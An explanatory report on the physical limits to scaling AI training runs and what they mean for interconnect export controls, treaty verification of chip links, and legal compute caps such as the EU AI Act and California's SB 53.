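The paper covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Much of the hardware is used to generate text, which is easy to spread out because each copy of the model can generate answers without exchanging gradients with the others. Each copy needs only the prompts and, occasionally, new parameters.

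Generation accounts for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the hardware. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, which takes a third of the arithmetic needed to train on it. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if developers train on every answer, and 57% if they train on one in four. Its share of chip time is larger than its share of FLOP because the chips produce each answer one token at a time, which often means multiplying large matrices by only a few tokens.

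Reinforcement learning has its own sequential limit. An answer of 100,000 tokens, written at 100 tokens per second, takes about 17 minutes. If each update had to wait for answers that long, only about 7,900 updates would fit into three months. Developers can reduce the waiting by letting copies of the model write answers with slightly outdated parameters. Because this limit is separate from the one on pretraining, a model's total training compute could pass 2×10^28 FLOP without its pretraining reaching the cliff.

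### The three-year forecast

In November 2024, Epoch AI said that training runs would reach 2×10^28 FLOP in around three years, but its own figures imply a date between mid-2028 and early 2029. Going from 5×10^25 to 2×10^28 FLOP is a 400-fold increase, which takes 3.7 years at fivefold annual growth and 4.3 years at fourfold growth. The paper's abstract rounds the gap to two orders of magnitude, which would take 3.2 years at its growth rate of 4.2 times a year.

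Training compute has kept up with the trend. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's research summary listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and put annual growth at four to six times. More recently, the *New York Times* put the training of GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

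When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, training runs still had to grow about 20-fold to reach 2×10^28 FLOP. At four to six times a year, they would reach that size between May and November 2028. Meeting the original forecast of late 2027 would require growth of about 13 times a year. These estimates count all training compute, including any reinforcement learning, so a single pretraining run of that size would probably come later.

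Longer runs would also delay the problem. Epoch AI's analysis of training time found that frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. It estimates that beyond about nine months, developers would do better to wait for improved hardware and algorithms, and that the trend will reach this length around May 2027. Since both limits grow with the square of training time, a nine-month run would have a cliff of about 2×10^29 FLOP on H100s. Once runs stop getting longer, developers would have to rely more on adding chips, which makes data movement harder.

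### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's 2024 scaling study estimated how large a training run other constraints would allow by 2030, assuming that runs last between two and nine months:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Bandwidth between data centers | 3×10^29 to 2×10^31 |
| Chip manufacturing | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 |
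| Training data | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, and that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. It did not include the utilization cliff, which is a tenth of that amount in the H100 baseline. But its example of a run that size takes over 300 days on a five-gigawatt campus. With that much time, even the H100 cliff would rise to about 2×10^29 FLOP, so the two estimates are compatible.

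The 2.5 million H100s needed for a three-month run at the baseline cliff would draw more than four gigawatts, at the 1,700 watts per GPU that the scaling study allows for the chip, cooling and other equipment. *Trends in AI* describes today's largest AI data centers as approaching one gigawatt. Newer chips would use less power for the same work. Renting the H100s for the run at September 2024 prices would cost around $19 billion.

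The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, it could perform about 5×10^27 FLOP in three months, a quarter of the way to the baseline cliff. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for about 1.2×10^28 FLOP under the same assumptions. Using 8-bit precision could double both FLOP totals.

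Growth may also slow before runs get that large. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Leading laboratories' compute can grow faster than the total only if their share of it rises. Epoch AI's analysis of who uses AI compute suggests that within a few years their growth could depend much more directly on chip production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If training compute grew only 3.3-fold a year after GPT-6 Astra, it would reach 2×10^28 FLOP in early 2029.

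## What the limits mean for interconnect controls and compute caps

The utilization cliff and the latency wall are physical limits that only better hardware or different training methods can change. An interconnect limit is a ceiling that a government or treaty places on the bandwidth between chips or groups of chips. A compute cap is a legal limit on the FLOP that a developer may use to train a model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists the two policies separately, with compute thresholds defining how much training is allowed and interconnect limits serving as one way to restrict what a data center can do.

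### The argument for restricting links

Restricting fast links makes sense if large training runs need them, permitted uses can continue without them, and the restricted developer cannot compensate for their absence. All three claims are open to dispute.

With current training methods, large runs need fast links, but low-communication training reduces the need. Much of the work in reinforcement learning already needs little communication. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds that bandwidth limits might not slow AI research at all once AI systems can invent new algorithms quickly.

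The main permitted use would be inference, or running a finished model for its users. Separate copies of a model do not need to communicate during inference. But a single copy of a large model can occupy dozens of chips that exchange data constantly, so a limit should restrict the links between such groups of chips and not the links within them. Export rules suit this poorly because they usually regulate individual chips, and a chip has the same links however its owner uses it.

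A restricted developer could also compensate by using more chips, training for longer, adapting its software or buying from another supplier. The cost would depend on how tight the limit is.

### What halving the bandwidth would do

A limit that halved the bandwidth between H100 nodes would lower the cliff 16-fold, from 2×10^28 to about 10^27 FLOP, because the cliff varies with the fourth power of network bandwidth. The new level is roughly the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph do not work through this case, but the result follows from their equations.

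This would not prevent larger runs. For the original run of 2×10^28 FLOP, each node would need pieces of work four times as large, so only about 625,000 GPUs could stay fully busy, a quarter of the original 2.5 million. Using five million GPUs, eight times as many, would halve utilization but finish the work four times as fast, meeting the three-month deadline. The 16-fold drop in the cliff would therefore double the number of GPUs needed and raise the rental cost from about $19 billion to $38 billion. A developer could also keep full efficiency by training for a year instead of three months.

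### Link speed in US export rules

In October 2022, the US government began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and excluding memory, and that scored at least 4,800 on a performance measure. The score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation. The A100 met both conditions. Its NVLink connections carry 600 gigabytes per second, and it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992.

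NVIDIA responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and later the H800. Their NVLink connections carried 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Both did the arithmetic used for AI training as fast as the originals, and neither needed a license under the 2022 rule.

The H800's slower connections were between chips inside a node, whereas the halving example concerns links between nodes. An H100's connection to other nodes carries 100 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, far below the 2022 threshold, and H800 clusters could use the same connection. By the paper's formula, the two chips have the same cliff unless the links inside the node become the bottleneck.

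DeepSeek showed that developers could work around the H800's slower links. It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. According to its technical report, it designed its software around the hardware and avoided tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on fast links within a node. The run was thousands of times smaller than one at which Epoch AI expects hardware utilization to fall sharply, so it is weak evidence about training at that scale.

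The US government dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited public comments, recent technological developments and its analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. It had also learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as useful for training AI models as the controlled ones, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

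*Where the Chips Fall*, a review of the controls by the think tank CSIS, argues that officials had overrated link speed as a chokepoint and underestimated what buyers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It adds that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed or sell chips with adjustable speeds. The 2022 rule covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed, but it relied on the figures in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

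The 2023 rule uses only arithmetic performance and performance density, which is the performance score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Its thresholds for data-center chips are:

| Performance score | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice, or a license if the government objects |
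| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice, or a license if the government objects |

The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so they needed licenses once link speed was no longer a criterion. The density test covers smaller chips that buyers might combine in large numbers. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the test was meant to stop buyers from stringing chips together to achieve similar performance.

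NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had NVLink connections as fast as the H100's but slower arithmetic, scoring 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Under the paper's formula, the H20 has a higher cliff than the H100 because slower chips spend less time waiting for data. But it would take about 17 million H20s to match the arithmetic of the 2.5 million H100s at the baseline cliff, so the higher cliff is of little use to a developer who cannot get enough chips to reach it.

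Link speed became a criterion again in April 2025. NVIDIA said in a securities filing that the government had told it that it needed a license to export the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. In January 2026, the government eased its policy and began reviewing license applications case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The 2023 thresholds stayed in place.

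### Huawei's linked systems

Chinese developers can also buy from Huawei, which compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and performs about 300 petaflops (300×10^15 operations per second) at 16-bit precision, compared with about 180 for NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack. Huawei uses more than five times as many chips for about 1.7 times the computing speed. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated in 2025 that the system draws almost four times as much power as the NVIDIA rack, or about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

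If the whole system counts as one large node, the paper's formula implies that latency would limit training before bandwidth did. This is probably too optimistic, because the formula leaves out traffic inside the node, and Huawei's system fills 16 racks. Still, it suggests that slow links are not Huawei's main problem. Matching the arithmetic of 2.5 million H100s would take more than three million 910Cs, all of which would have to be manufactured and powered. In September 2025, Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a much larger system designed to link 8,192 newer chips. Larger systems ease the communication problem but don't increase the supply of chips.

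### Blocking training while allowing inference

Some researchers have proposed much tighter interconnect limits so that one country could verify that another is not training large models. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND suggested the "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but cannot easily be networked with other chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks among the security features that could help chips avoid stricter export controls.

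*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adapted the idea to chips already in use. Operators would divide a data center into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Inspectors could check the networking equipment through visits and security cameras, without access to the developer's code, data or models.

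To choose a limit, Scher and Thiergart compared the traffic from training and inference, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B as an example. In ordinary data-parallel training, each pod sends and receives about 812 gigabytes of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. For inference, a pod only has to receive users' text and return answers. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this takes at most 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

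Low-communication training narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that it could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second, and suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second. That limit is enough for inference in their example but would make this kind of training about a hundred times slower. It is 1/400,000 of the usual 400 gigabits per second, a far deeper cut than the halving considered above.

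They also considered pipeline parallelism, citing Erdil and Schneider-Joseph on its advantages when bandwidth is scarce. Training this way needs at least 1,000 times as much traffic as inference, a much smaller gap than for data parallelism. Even so, in their example the limit would hold training to about 1,250 tokens per second after heavy compression, roughly 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

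Under such a strict limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose allowing full-speed transfers occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit would still allow training inside a single pod, where 128 H100s running at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision could perform about 4×10^23 FLOP in three months. An agreement would need smaller pods as chips get faster.

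Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small prototype under the supervision of Aaron Scher, one of the authors of the 2024 proposal. They used two nodes with two A100s each, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link, and measured the traffic between them:

| Workload | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 kB/s |
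| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 1 MB/s |

Low-communication training cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The training was still easy to distinguish from inference because the nodes exchanged large amounts of data whenever they synchronized.

It is less clear where to set the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit eight times higher than the one from 2024, which their image-generation test would have exceeded. They estimate 1.4 megabytes per second for a modern 72-GPU node running DeepSeek-R1, which is above even their new limit. As inference gets faster, it creates more legitimate traffic, so the limit would have to rise, leaving a smaller gap between inference traffic and that of the most economical forms of training.

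The prototype was also very small, with models that fit on one or two GPUs, whereas commercial inference often spreads one model across dozens. The experiment did not cover reinforcement learning, in which much of the work looks like inference. The monitoring software ran on the inspected party's own machines, so that party could falsify the results, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The experiment supports the basic distinction between training and inference traffic, but a treaty would need much more secure equipment.

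### Compute caps

A compute cap applies to the total FLOP used in training, regardless of how the developer connects its chips. Of the three measures below, only the treaty proposal is a cap. The EU and California thresholds allow larger runs but impose duties on the developer.

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Distance below the baseline cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 treaty proposal | 10^24 | Training is banned | 20,000 times |
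| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents | 2,000 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers must meet transparency and incident-reporting rules | 200 times |

The treaty would also require monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. California's law carries penalties of up to $1 million.

Physical limits cannot replace any of these measures. GPT-6 Astra's training used about 10^27 FLOP, which is ten times the highest threshold in the table and a thousand times what the treaty would allow. Even with halved bandwidth, the cliff would be ten times California's threshold. The cliff also rises as links improve, while a legal threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's threshold is static and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26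 FLOP.

Some rules have set thresholds for both compute and link speed. Executive Order 14110, which the US government revoked in January 2025, required reporting for clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. The order used network speed to help identify clusters suited to large training runs, but did not limit that speed.

To enforce a cap, regulators need a way to check how much compute a developer has used. According to Ansari, the EU, US and UK have all relied on developers' own figures. Chips could in principle count their operations and stop at a set total, but Ansari cites estimates that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Rahman (2026) built on the Epoch model in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concluded that regulators cannot rely only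 on the visibility of large clusters to enforce caps.
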